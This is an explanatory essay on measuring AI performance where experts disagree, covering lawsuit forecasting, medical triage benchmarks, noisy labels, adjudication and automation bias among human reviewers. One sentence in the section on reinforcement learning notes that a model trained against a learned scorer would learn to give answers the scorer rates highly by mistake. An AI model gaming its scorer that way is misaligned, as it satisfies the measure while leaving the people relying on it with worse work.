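More information improved forecasts for some lawsuits but not the hardest ones. Lera and colleagues compared their full model with a simpler one that used only basic facts, such as the area of law and the types of parties. The extra information raised overall accuracy from 58% to 61%. They then sorted the documents into fifteen groups by *entropy*, which is zero when a forecast gives one outcome all the probability and highest when it gives each of the three possible outcomes a third. The extra information raised accuracy by as much as nine percentage points in groups with low or middling entropy, but not at all in the group with the highest. In the lowest group, the two models rarely disagreed, and when they did, the full model was right 90% of the time and the simpler one 2%. In the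 highest group, they disagreed on 45% of the documents, and the simpler model was right slightly more often.

Part of this pattern follows from how the study defines a hard case. The entropy comes from the full model's forecasts, so a lawsuit counts as hard only if its outcome still looks uncertain after the model has used the extra information. A lawsuit whose outcome was unclear from the basic facts but became predictable with the details would count as easy. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems that extra information is useless in difficult cases. It does show that many cases stay uncertain after the model has used everything on the record. Lera and colleagues can't tell whether the law leaves these cases open or the parties know something that isn't in the court files.

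Easy cases also end sooner, so older lawsuits are harder to predict on average. Average entropy, a measure of unpredictability, was about 0.77 for the earliest documents and 0.88 for the latest, but the rise disappeared when Lera and colleagues compared cases of the same final length. The long cases had been hard to predict from their first filing. An insurer that used such a model only for lawsuits more than two years old should therefore expect worse forecasts than the published average, even if the model works as well as it did in the test.

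These lawsuits were hard to predict, but most of the forecasts were easy to check afterwards because the court recorded how each case ended. If a settlement was recorded only as a dismissal, though, the study counted it as a loss for the plaintiff. The records also don't show whether the judge was right, so a model that advises a judge needs a different test from one that advises an insurer on how much money to set aside.

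### The cases that a benchmark can't score

A benchmark needs an answer key, so its designers have to decide how to handle cases that have no single right answer. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models judge the urgency of a medical problem, reports how such cases were handled. The model reads a description and picks one of four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

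The benchmark has 914 cases from five public datasets, including short clinical descriptions, conversations with chatbots and posts from a medical forum on Reddit. Five emergency physicians from a panel of 20 separately rated each of 667 cases. The answers for the other 247 came from the original datasets. The final set has 527 clear cases with one accepted level, 170 boundary cases with two acceptable neighbouring levels, and 217 ambiguous cases on which the physicians were too divided to give an answer.

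The main accuracy score requires an exact match and counts only the 527 clear cases, which are 58% of the benchmark. It includes only 180 of the 362 forum posts, which patients wrote themselves. Linzmayer and colleagues reasonably analyse the other 387 cases separately, since nobody can mark an answer wrong when physicians disagree about what is right. They had already removed 84 cases, mostly because the descriptions were too vague to rate, though a chatbot has to reply when a user sends such a message. One said only that an infant had been crying for two hours.

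The researchers tested twelve models in April 2026. On the clear cases, scores ranged from 53.3% for Llama 3.3 70B to 85.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, with an average of 70.6%. These scores depended heavily on the mix of cases. The models averaged 79.4% on clear cases from HealthBench, one of the five datasets, and 61.1% on those from the forum posts. But three quarters of the clear HealthBench cases were emergencies, which the models recognised most reliably. When the researchers gave the four levels of urgency equal weight, every model's score fell. The ranking of the models changed much less, so the benchmark is better evidence of which model to choose than of how often that model will be right in a particular clinic.

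All twelve models were also more likely to understate the urgency when they answered in ordinary conversation instead of picking a level. Claude Opus 4.7 understated it in 7% of clear cases when it had to pick a level and in about 25% when it replied freely. A common failure was to suggest calling a doctor first and mention the emergency department only later. A hospital planning to offer patients a chatbot would learn little about this risk from the multiple-choice score.

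On the boundary cases, between 74% and 91% of the models' answers fell within the accepted pair. These figures aren't directly comparable with the lower scores on clear cases, which have only one accepted answer. Someone guessing at random would be right half the time on a boundary case and a quarter of the time on a clear one.

For the ambiguous cases, Linzmayer and colleagues compared the spread of the models' answers with the spread of the physicians' ratings. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same question five times each and pooled the answers. In 91.2% of the ambiguous cases, more than half of the pooled answers gave the same level. The physicians were comparably certain in only 8.3%. The physicians' figure was bound to be low because the researchers had picked cases on which the physicians disagreed, but the models' figure means that an office that accepted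 any answer backed by a majority among several models would have treated nearly all of these disputed cases as settled.

A majority among models could still be useful if the models had noticed something that divided physicians had missed, and the benchmark can't rule this out. But there is some evidence that a model can understand why a case is difficult and still give an answer that an expert rejects. The researchers showed GPT-5.4 the physicians' ratings and asked it to choose a level and explain why the physicians disagreed. Another emergency physician, who wasn't told that a model had written the explanations, reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases. This physician rated every explanation at least 4 out of 5 but agreed with the chosen level in only 10 cases. In one case, a patient had pupils of different sizes after a head injury. The physician and GPT-5.4 agreed that the question was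 whether the difference was new, but the physician would have sent the patient to the emergency department, while GPT-5.4 chose monitoring at home.

The 50% figure is rough because it comes from one reviewer and a small set of cases. Still, an organisation that asks its model only for a label would miss the deciding question, which the physician found to be the most reliable part of the answer. It could ask for that question as well and, where possible, get the missing fact from the patient.

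### Training on answers that a program can check

Training methods may widen the gap between clear and contested cases. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works well when a program can score the attempts, as it can for sums and much software. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to this kind of training. Reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm.

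The cost of scoring explains much of the difference. If training requires 100,000 scored attempts, a computer can test that many short programs cheaply. But if three claims officers each took ten minutes to judge each answer about reasonable care, scoring that many answers would take 50,000 hours of work, and their votes would often conflict. A developer could instead train a second model to imitate the officers and score the answers. This would cost far less, but the first model would learn to give whatever answers the second model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

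Training on checkable tasks might still improve a model's judgment elsewhere. A model that has learned to follow a long proof may also be better at following a complicated insurance policy. The recent evidence on how far such skills carry over comes mostly from AI research, where evaluators want to know whether models can do the work of the people who build them.

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report on publicly available models. Its title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the length of the tasks that models can complete is still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered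 none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) reports a more realistic test. The researchers gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished research papers, one question per agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credit and access to computers for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission. The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

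The agents failed mostly because of poor judgment. They proposed sensible ideas, similar to those of the human authors, but dismissed them after tests on small datasets they had put together themselves. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents added caveats instead of changing course. Both agents used less than half of their credit. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways.

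Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers may also have been harsher because they knew an AI had written the work and because each had spent months on a different answer to the same question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems and planned to repeat the test with newer models. The contrast within each project is more convincing than the low marks, because the same agent, with the same time and money, succeeded at the engineering but failed at deciding what was worth doing.

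Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They support this with the rejected papers, which all three helped to study. The rejections are evidence of a gap in the summer of 2026, but showing that it is growing would require measuring it at least twice. The gap could be growing if training keeps improving checkable skills faster than other skills, or shrinking in areas where nobody has found a good way to measure progress.

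Agents can succeed at some tasks that lack an automatic score. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. A person had to step in once, after the agent forgot where it had stored some login details. The work was long and messy, but it had a clear goal, and anyone could check whether the app was in the store. Research has no comparably clear endpoint, and the agents in the rejected projects had trouble recognising when a problem was adequately solved.

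Insurance disputes resemble research in that no program can check whether a customer took reasonable care of a bicycle. But deciding that question takes minutes, while the research agents had to plan and revise their work over several days. A model that is bad at running a research project may still be good at reading a letter about a stolen bicycle and weighing the arguments. To find out, the office would have to test the model on disputed claims from the office's own files.

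## What can be measured when experts disagree on the answer

Suppose the insurance office does test its model on disputed claims. Five claims officers vote separately on each claim, and the manager treats the majority's answer as correct. The model matches the majority on 62% of the claims. The manager can't tell whether that is poor until she knows how often a sixth officer would match the same majority.

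### An expert as a coin toss

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple way to estimate an expert's accuracy when experts disagree. Let *p* be the share of experts who choose the majority's answer to a question. If three out of five officers think a customer took reasonable care, *p* is 0.6. The method assumes that another expert with similar training will choose the majority's answer with the same probability, so that expert's expected accuracy over many such questions is *p*.

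On claims that split the others three to two, the sixth officer would therefore score about 60%, however good she is at her job. She is unlikely to score much higher by luck on a test of 100 such claims. The standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/100), is about 5 percentage points, so a score of 80% is four standard errors above the expected score, and the probability of getting at least 80 right is 0.000016. If 90% of officers would agree on each claim, that probability is 0.99. Luck matters more in small tests. With ten claims and *p* at 0.6, she has a 17% chance of getting at least eight right, and someone tossing a fair coin has a 5% chance.

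If an office required 80% accuracy on such claims, its own staff would fail along with the model. If the officers split evenly, an expert and someone tossing a coin have the same expected score, so the test can't distinguish between them.

Elangovan and colleagues checked the prediction on 500 chest X-rays from Stanford Health Care. Five radiologists had separately marked whether each X-ray showed various conditions, such as an enlarged heart, and the majority's answer became the label. The researchers scored three other radiologists and four AI models on nine conditions. When all five had agreed, the other three radiologists matched the label about 95% of the time. When the five had split three to two, the other three matched it 63% of the time, close to the predicted 60%.

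On the X-rays that split the five radiologists, the average gap between the other radiologists and the models nearly vanished when measured by F1, which combines the share of a reader's positive findings that are right with the share of true positives the reader finds. The gap in plain accuracy shrank but often remained. For example, one of the nine categories was support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. On the 345 X-rays where the five radiologists agreed about support devices, the other radiologists were right 98% of the time, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 were each right 72% of the time. On the 50 where the five disagreed, the other radiologists were right 67% of the time, Gemini 3 62% and GPT-5.1 60%. A hospital that tested the models only on disputed X-rays might conclude that they were almost as good as its staff, and miss that they were wrong about support devices on 28% of the X-rays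 where the five radiologists agreed.

Another of the study's examples is weaker than it looks. For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3 had an F1 of 0.66 across all X-rays, against 0.68 for the radiologists, but only 0.35 against 0.70 where the five had agreed. About six of those 162 undisputed X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so a handful of mistakes could have produced most of the gap. Gemini 3's accuracy on the same 162 was 91%, against 98% for the radiologists.

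Disagreement among experts also makes it harder to tell which of two models is better. On the X-rays that radiologists disagreed on, the older Gemini 2.5 appeared to beat Gemini 3, although Gemini 3 did better where the radiologists agreed.

### Where the coin toss misleads

The method assumes that the majority's answer is the right one to score against, that experts are interchangeable, and that an expert's answer to one question doesn't affect her answer to the next. It also treats the observed vote as a good estimate of opinion in the whole profession, but five votes give only a rough estimate. If 60% of all officers would pay a claim, a panel of five will vote to refuse it 32% of the time.

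If some officers consistently refuse almost every doubtful claim, officers aren't interchangeable, and their decisions can't be treated as random draws with the same probability. The average officer may still score about *p*, but individual scores will vary more than the standard error suggests.

*p* is not an upper limit for an AI model either. A model that had learned how officers usually vote could give the more popular answer every time, instead of 60% of the time, and would then score 68% against panels of five. Elangovan and colleagues mention simulations in which models scored 67% and people scored 57%, and reply that chance alone could produce differences of this size. That is true of small tests, but a model could also score higher because it predicts votes better than any single officer does, without being any better at deciding what reasonable care requires.

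When an independent fact exists, answers should be judged against it, not against the vote. If the officers vote three to two that an engine failed because of wear, and a mechanic then opens it and finds a manufacturing fault, the two outvoted officers were right, and *p* measured only how popular the wrong answer was.

### What noisy labels cost

Suppose the office has claims of this sort, which have a right answer, but 30% of its labels are wrong. Suppose also that these errors have nothing to do with the mistakes its models make. With only two possible answers, a model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. If the model's true accuracy is *a*, its measured accuracy is:

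0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *a*) = 0.3 + 0.4*a*

If 30% of the labels are wrong, a model that is right 85% of the time will appear to score 64%, and one that is right 80% of the time will appear to score 62%, so a true difference of 5 percentage points shrinks to 2. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong, differences shrink by a factor of 1 − 2*e*, and they disappear when half the labels are wrong. This factor is a special case of a formula from epidemiology that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models that grade other models' answers.

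The smaller difference is also harder to detect. Suppose both models judge the same 1,000 claims and disagree on 150. The better model is right on 100 of these and the other on 50, a lead of 50 claims. Scored against the noisy labels, the better model matches 70 of the 100 labels where it was right and 15 of the 50 where it was wrong, for a total of 85. The other model matches the remaining 65, so the lead falls to 20. Chance can shift the result about as much as before, because the models still disagree on 150 claims, but the lead is only two fifths as large.

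The number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so a drop from 5 to 2 multiplies it by 6.25. To have an 80% chance of detecting the better model at the usual 5% significance level, the office would need about 460 claims with perfect labels and about 2,900 with noisy ones, which is nearly two months of its open claims. If each model judged a separate sample, noisy labels would increase the number needed about tenfold at these accuracies.

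An office that knew its labels' error rate could undo the shrinkage by subtracting 0.3 from the measured 64% and dividing by 0.4, which gives 85% again. But the correction magnifies random error along with the difference. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the corrected figure scales as 1/*J*², where *J* is the labels' sensitivity plus their specificity minus one. Here *J* is 0.4, so the factor is again 6.25. To learn the error rate, the office also needs some claims whose true answers it knows, and a dispute over reasonable care has no such answer to find.

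The weakest part of the calculation is often the assumption that the labels' errors are unrelated to the models' errors. If officers have long misread a clause about water damage, and the office trains a model on their past decisions, the model will repeat the misreading and the test will count it as correct. Shared errors like this can put the worse model ahead, while unrelated errors only hide the better model's lead. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found a version of this in ten standard test sets. On the mislabelled items, models with more capacity did better than simpler ones against the original labels and worse against the corrected ones. With slightly more label errors, the wrong model would have scored higher on the benchmarks. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found that correcting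 the labels substantially changed the ranking of systems that turn questions into database queries. In both studies, people could look at a label and see that it was wrong.

### Carelessness

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) write in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* that machine learning researchers commonly treat all disagreement among labelers as noise. Their statistical framework separates the effects of an item's difficulty, the labeler's lasting habits, and passing circumstances such as tiredness. It also allows for tasks in which the true answer differs from person to person. An office that wants to reduce disagreement needs to know whether its officers are careless, lack information or apply conflicting standards, because the remedies differ.

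Carelessness is the easiest cause of disagreement to fix. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), people rated critiques of arguments. Large disagreements about correctness often arose because someone had misjudged by eye what proportion of a critique's claims were correct, and the raters could usually resolve these disagreements easily. Adding experts also reduces careless errors. If each expert independently slips on one claim in ten, a majority of five will be wrong on fewer than one in 100.

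Researchers can estimate how much disagreement comes from slips by asking the same person the same question twice. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues did this for toxic comments online in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021). They reasoned that if a person departs from her usual answer with probability *f*, two of her answers will differ with probability 2*f*(1 − *f*). Their main dataset had 1.8 million comments, each rated by four to ten people, and about 100,000 repeated ratings. On one group of closely divided comments, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which implies that about 18% of the ratings were slips. The researchers removed the estimated slips and scored classifiers against the individual opinions that remained.

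Classifiers for this task had seemed nearly perfect. The usual score, ROC AUC, is the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One popular design scored 0.97 when tested against the majority's labels but 0.73 against individual opinions. Even a hypothetical classifier that always gave the majority's answer scored only 0.73 against individual opinions. People rarely disagree about which meaning of a word a sentence uses, and on that task the hypothetical classifier was 99.7% accurate.

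The low toxicity score therefore came mostly from the question, not the classifier. The exact figure is less certain, because another way of estimating slips raised the imaginary classifier's score to 0.81. The raters were also crowd workers, so the study did not show whether experts would agree more.

### Missing information

In HealthBench, a medical benchmark, physicians judged whether a model's reply to a health question met a written criterion, such as whether it asked for the context it needed. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 cases, each a combination of a conversation, a reply and one of 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases. They judged that the reply met the criterion 77% of the time. Two people who did so at random at that rate would disagree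 in about 35% of cases, so the physicians agreed more often than they would by chance, but not by a wide margin.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in their judgments, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% varied from case to case, which includes both disagreement and ordinary differences between good and bad replies that both physicians judged alike. The researchers could explain little of the disagreement itself. The criterion accounted for only 3.6 to 6.9% of its variance. A program that used features such as the length of the reply was only slightly better than chance at predicting which cases would divide physicians, and one that used the meaning of the text was no better than chance, so an office could not count on software to pick out its contested claims by reading them.

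The one feature that did matter was the kind of uncertainty in the conversation. For 8,526 of the cases, a separate group of physicians had recorded whether the conversation left anything uncertain, and why. When information was missing or the wording was unclear, the graders disagreed 28.0% of the time. When the only uncertainty was that medicine has no settled answer, they disagreed 13.4% of the time, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty.

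The graders were judging replies rather than choosing treatments, so this doesn't necessarily mean that experts agree when the medicine itself is ambiguous. Two physicians can agree that the evidence is unsettled and that a reply admitting this is a good one. Disagreement was lowest, at 19.2%, in the group of criteria about whether a reply expressed suitable uncertainty. Ambiguity might have mattered much more if the physicians had had to decide what the patient should do.

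The result does show that getting more facts can help. If supplying the missing information brought disagreement in those conversations down to 13%, the overall rate in this subset would fall from about 19% to 13%. That is a substantial improvement, but most of the disagreement would remain, and the estimate assumes that the lack of information caused the extra disagreement. Adding more experts would not have the same effect. If the claim form doesn't say when a pipe burst, 20 officers would still have to guess whether the policy was in force.

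Some of the remaining disagreement may come from carelessness, but nobody can say how much because no physician in the dataset judged the same case twice. About 94% of the cases also had only two graders, so there was no majority when they disagreed.

### Conflicting standards

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found experts who disagreed for reasons they could explain. Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with the rating scales and discussing their differences, then rated 360 replies that AI models had written to invented messages about mental health. Each psychiatrist scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and the risk of harm. Only about 27% of the variance in the ratings reflected real differences between replies. By a common convention, anything below 40% is poor reliability.

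The psychiatrists disagreed most clearly about whether a reply was open enough about the limits of AI. One gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. A more lenient colleague gave 170 replies a 4, and the strict psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2, so averaging their scores would produce a 3 that represents neither view. Interviews showed that the strict psychiatrist gave high marks only to replies that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional, while the lenient one was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

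A clearer scoring guide could have removed much of this disagreement by stating whether a reply needs an explicit reminder. The two psychiatrists might then have given the same scores while still disagreeing about whether the guide was right. Other differences would be harder to settle with a guide. One psychiatrist looked first for anything that could hurt the user, and another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the user close the chat and not seek help again.

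Jafari and colleagues also found that the psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide than about replies on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). On a five-point scale, ratings differed from the mean by an average of 0.60 points for suicide and 0.46 for ADHD. This difference is statistically significant but small, so the interviews are better evidence of a conflict over standards than this comparison is.

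Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each view is. A panel of 300 could show that, which would be useful, but the views would still be incompatible. More facts would not help much either if two experts would still apply different criteria after learning everything about the user.

### One answer or the whole vote

Many organisations have a senior person settle disagreements, a practice known as adjudication. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a careful version of this for building the answer keys used to calibrate AI judges. A senior expert decides each disputed item. If experts keep disagreeing about a standard, the team revises the definition or the scale. If they understand the standard but still differ, which the paper calls "reasonable pluralism", a larger group decides.

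This has advantages for an insurer. An adjudicator who rereads the file may catch a slip or a missing date. Two customers who left their bicycles unlocked for two minutes are more likely to get the same answer. And if 60% of its officers would have paid a claim, the office still can't pay 60% of it. Gordon and colleagues make a similar point about platforms, which have to either remove a comment or leave it up. A model that predicts a 60–40 split exactly gets a perfect score for the prediction, but 40% of people will object even if the platform sides with the majority.

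When experts apply conflicting standards, adjudication produces a decision rather than uncovering a right answer. Elangovan and colleagues treat the adjudicator's label as one more opinion, since a different adjudicator might have chosen differently. A single label also hides how divided the experts were. Suppose five claims officers review two claims that the answer key marks as payable. All five would pay the first, but two would refuse the second. A model that refuses both is marked wrong twice, with no difference between the two errors. Borgohain and Mariathas argue for keeping all the experts' answers, so that a benchmark can distinguish a model that was wrong from one that sided with a minority of physicians.

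Scoring against the whole vote requires many votes per claim, because a few votes don't reliably show how much officers disagree. If 90% of all officers would agree about a claim, a panel of three will still split 27% of the time. An office that collects three votes per claim would therefore mistake many fairly clear claims for contested ones.

A model can also agree with experts more than they agree with each other without understanding the subject better. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) used AI judges and human experts to check which claims appeared in answers to biomedical questions. The average kappa with an expert was 0.59 for one AI judge and 0.55 for the other, compared with 0.48 between two experts. The paper calls this "alignment with a noisy panel, not superiority to it". For example, if two experts each independently side with the majority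 on 80% of claims, they will agree with each other on 68% (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always sides with the majority will agree with each of them on 80%, even if it understands the claims no better than they do.

Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving out cases on which experts disagree. *Simultaneous hyperkinetic movement disorders phenotyping* (2026), a study of movement disorders in children, had five clinicians look for each symptom. Its stricter evaluations counted a symptom as present if at least three or four clinicians saw it and as absent only if none did, and left the rest unscored. This gives cleaner labels and is a sensible way to test whether a system can recognise clear cases. Gordon and colleagues object to removing disputed examples because the system will still face the hardest cases when it is in use. Their objection is especially strong for an office that sends its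 model mainly disputed cases.

It is better to report clear and uncertain cases separately. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for predictions of neurological recovery. For patients whose outcome is a valid label, it compares the prediction with what happened. For uncertain patients, it measures how far the predicted probability is from the experts' combined estimate. It keeps the two results separate because the experts' estimate is a belief about recovery, not an observation of it.

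The insurance office could report the model's error rate on claims where its officers agree, and how far the model's answers are from the officers' vote on the rest. It could also count how often the model matches the adjudicator. That count measures whether the model follows the office's policy, which an employer can reasonably want to know, but not whether the policy interprets "reasonable care" correctly.

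The office would still have to choose whose votes to count. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes jury learning, a later project by Gordon and colleagues in which moderators choose the mix of people whose opinions a toxicity classifier should follow. In a test, the moderators chose groups that were more diverse than the full set of raters, and 14% of the decisions changed. Without such a choice, the standard depends on who happened to label the data.

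### When a model settles the meaning

A model that applies a disputed term usually returns one answer, without a vote. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this ambiguity collapse and object that it bypasses the discussion through which people would normally choose a meaning. The person who gets the answer may also mistake the model's value judgment for a neutral fact. The choice can become permanent if the office uses one model's verdicts as the ground truth for testing the next, because the new model will score well by repeating the old one's interpretation of "reasonable care".

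Agreement between models doesn't solve this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which several models applied a principle about what benefits humanity and disagreed in 85% of the scenarios. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think that getting the models to agree by rewriting the principle could make matters worse, because agreement would suggest that only one answer had been reasonable. The models' agreement on AcuityBench's ambiguous cases might give the same impression.

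One objection is that institutions also have to settle on one answer. Courts interpret vague words, insurers publish definitions, and a claims officer who refuses a claim has chosen a meaning too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept this, and agree that a model often has to choose an interpretation to be useful. But they argue that models differ from institutions because models are so cheap and easy to use that one interpretation can spread very widely, because people are more likely to take a model's confident answer as final, and because institutions usually have procedures with identifiable authors, reasons and a right of appeal.

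The argument about procedures is the strongest, but it depends on how an organisation uses the model. An officer who refuses a claim with the words "reasonable care not taken" gives the customer very little to appeal against. A model's verdict could be easier to challenge if the office published its definition of reasonable care, recorded the competing interpretations and named a person responsible for the decision. The argument about scale is harder to answer this way. Ten officers with different views will treat similar customers differently, which is unfair, but their disagreements also show the manager that the policy is unclear. One model handling every claim could remove the inconsistency, but the manager could then miss the problem with the policy.

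Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe one way to restore the warning. In a content moderation system, a model judges each case against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people who write the policy, because the wording may need clarifying. This check is easy to run and needs no ground truth. But it tests only whether the verdict depends on the wording, so it can miss a claim that would divide the officers, as can comparing a model's repeated outputs.

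## How well people check AI on difficult cases

An insurer that can't measure its model's accuracy on disputed claims may instead have a claims officer review every answer. The model recommends paying or refusing the claim, and the officer accepts or overrides the recommendation. This protects customers only if she can recognise a wrong answer, which is hardest on claims where the right answer is difficult to establish.

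### What a reviewer needs

To catch an error, the officer needs her own view of the claim, time to form it, evidence beyond the model's explanation, and the authority to overrule the model. She can easily have all four when the model has only read a letter about a burst pipe, and nobody will object if she corrects a misreading.

Disputes are harder to review. Reviewing all 1,500 open claims properly would take 750 hours a month, the same as deciding them without a model. Allowing five minutes per claim instead of 30 would save 625 of those hours, but the officer would then mostly be judging whether the model's explanation sounds sensible. More time wouldn't help her determine whether the necklace was in the drawer. And if she disagrees with the model about whether a customer took reasonable care of a bicycle, she can't prove it wrong, so she may find it hard to insist on her own view.

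Showing reviewers more of a model's workings doesn't necessarily help them find mistakes. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined an assessment based on photographs with one based on specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, which meant agreement was no sign of accuracy. People who could see that the assessments agreed still followed the advice more often, while seeing a conflict didn't change their decisions. Written explanations improved accuracy, but mainly by getting people to follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. That helps if the advice is usually right, but could do harm on cases where it is often wrong.

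### Do people rely on AI more when they are unsure?

*Dealing with Uncertainty* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2024) tested how well 258 people checked AI advice when planning trips. In each of three tasks, people chose a route, saw an AI system's suggestion and made a final choice. One of the three suggestions was wrong. Depending on the group, people had to weigh four, eight or twelve factors, such as traffic and cost. Some planned an immediate trip with exact figures, while others planned a trip two weeks away with only ranges and probabilities.

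| | 4 factors | 8 factors | 12 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's route after first disagreeing | 18% | 26% | 34% |
| Kept a correct route when the AI's was wrong | 64% | 34% | 38% |
| Final choices that were right | 79% | 58% | 61% |

Always copying the AI would have given the right answer 67% of the time. People did better than that with four factors but worse with eight or twelve. Uncertainty about the future had a similar effect. People deferred to the AI in 31% of disagreements about later trips, compared with 22% for immediate ones, and their accuracy was 60% instead of 72%.

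On complex or later trips, people were more willing to back down when they disagreed with the AI, which matters more for a reviewer than how often they agreed with it overall. Their final choices matched its suggestions about as often on complex trips as on simple ones, and slightly less often on later trips than on immediate ones, because they disagreed more to begin with. The evidence on resisting bad advice is limited, since each person saw only one wrong suggestion. The effect was also inconsistent, since for later trips people used the advice better with twelve factors than with eight. Their stated trust in the AI stayed the same throughout, so a manager couldn't detect this kind of reliance by asking staff how much they trust the model.

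Social workers describe something similar. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed 13 workers who decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A program scores each report from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. All four supervisors and four of the nine call screeners said they used the score when they were unsure. One supervisor described having doubts about a case, seeing a high score and then feeling certain it needed investigating.

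The workers generally ignored scores between about 10 and 14 because they couldn't tell what they meant. They relied on the program when they were unsure and its score was clear, and used their own judgment when the score was unclear too. This is encouraging if the program's clear scores are reliable on cases that puzzle experienced staff, but otherwise a clear score could settle a case that deserved more thought. If a language model always returned a definite verdict, reviewers would have no unclear middle scores to prompt them to use their own judgment.

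Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman cite both studies in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* to support their untested hypothesis that judges will turn to chatbots mainly for hard questions. The computer simulations in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) point the same way: overreliance rose from about 0.02 on easy tasks to 0.38 on hard ones, although a good AI reduced the hard-task figure to 0.16. Because the decision-makers were simulated agents, this illustrates how the effect could arise but is little evidence that people behave that way.

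People may also forgive mistakes on hard cases more readily. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites earlier research in which people thought a model was less accurate after it failed a task described as easy than after it failed one described as difficult. An officer may therefore become suspicious of all the model's work after seeing it misread a date, but keep trusting it after seeing it misjudge a dispute. That would be reasonable if the model will handle only easy claims, but if it will handle mostly disputes, the misjudged dispute is better evidence of how it will perform.

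### Professionals and wrong advice

People in trip-planning experiments have little training and little at stake, so professionals might do better. Experiments in medicine suggest that experience helps but doesn't always prevent *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it.

The largest effect comes from a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions about how suspicious each one was. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for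 very experienced ones.

These figures compare wrong advice with correct advice, not with no advice. If correct suggestions helped the radiologists reach 80%, part of the drop came from losing that help. The AI was also simulated, and a hospital might stop using a real system that was wrong on 12 of 40 cases. The study is therefore strong evidence that advice can sway experts, but its figures are a poor estimate of how many AI errors radiologists would miss in a clinic.

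*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compares people's accuracy under misleading AI advice with their unaided accuracy. In a task for dermatology professionals, accuracy fell from 51.0% to 43.9%, and in a task about art for non-experts it fell from 51.2% to 34.0%. When the AI contradicted a correct answer, the dermatology participants kept their answer 85% of the time on average. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 10% of the time. They may have resisted bad advice more because they rarely changed their minds than because they spotted errors. In the art task, people who did better under misleading advice tended to do worse when the AI was right.

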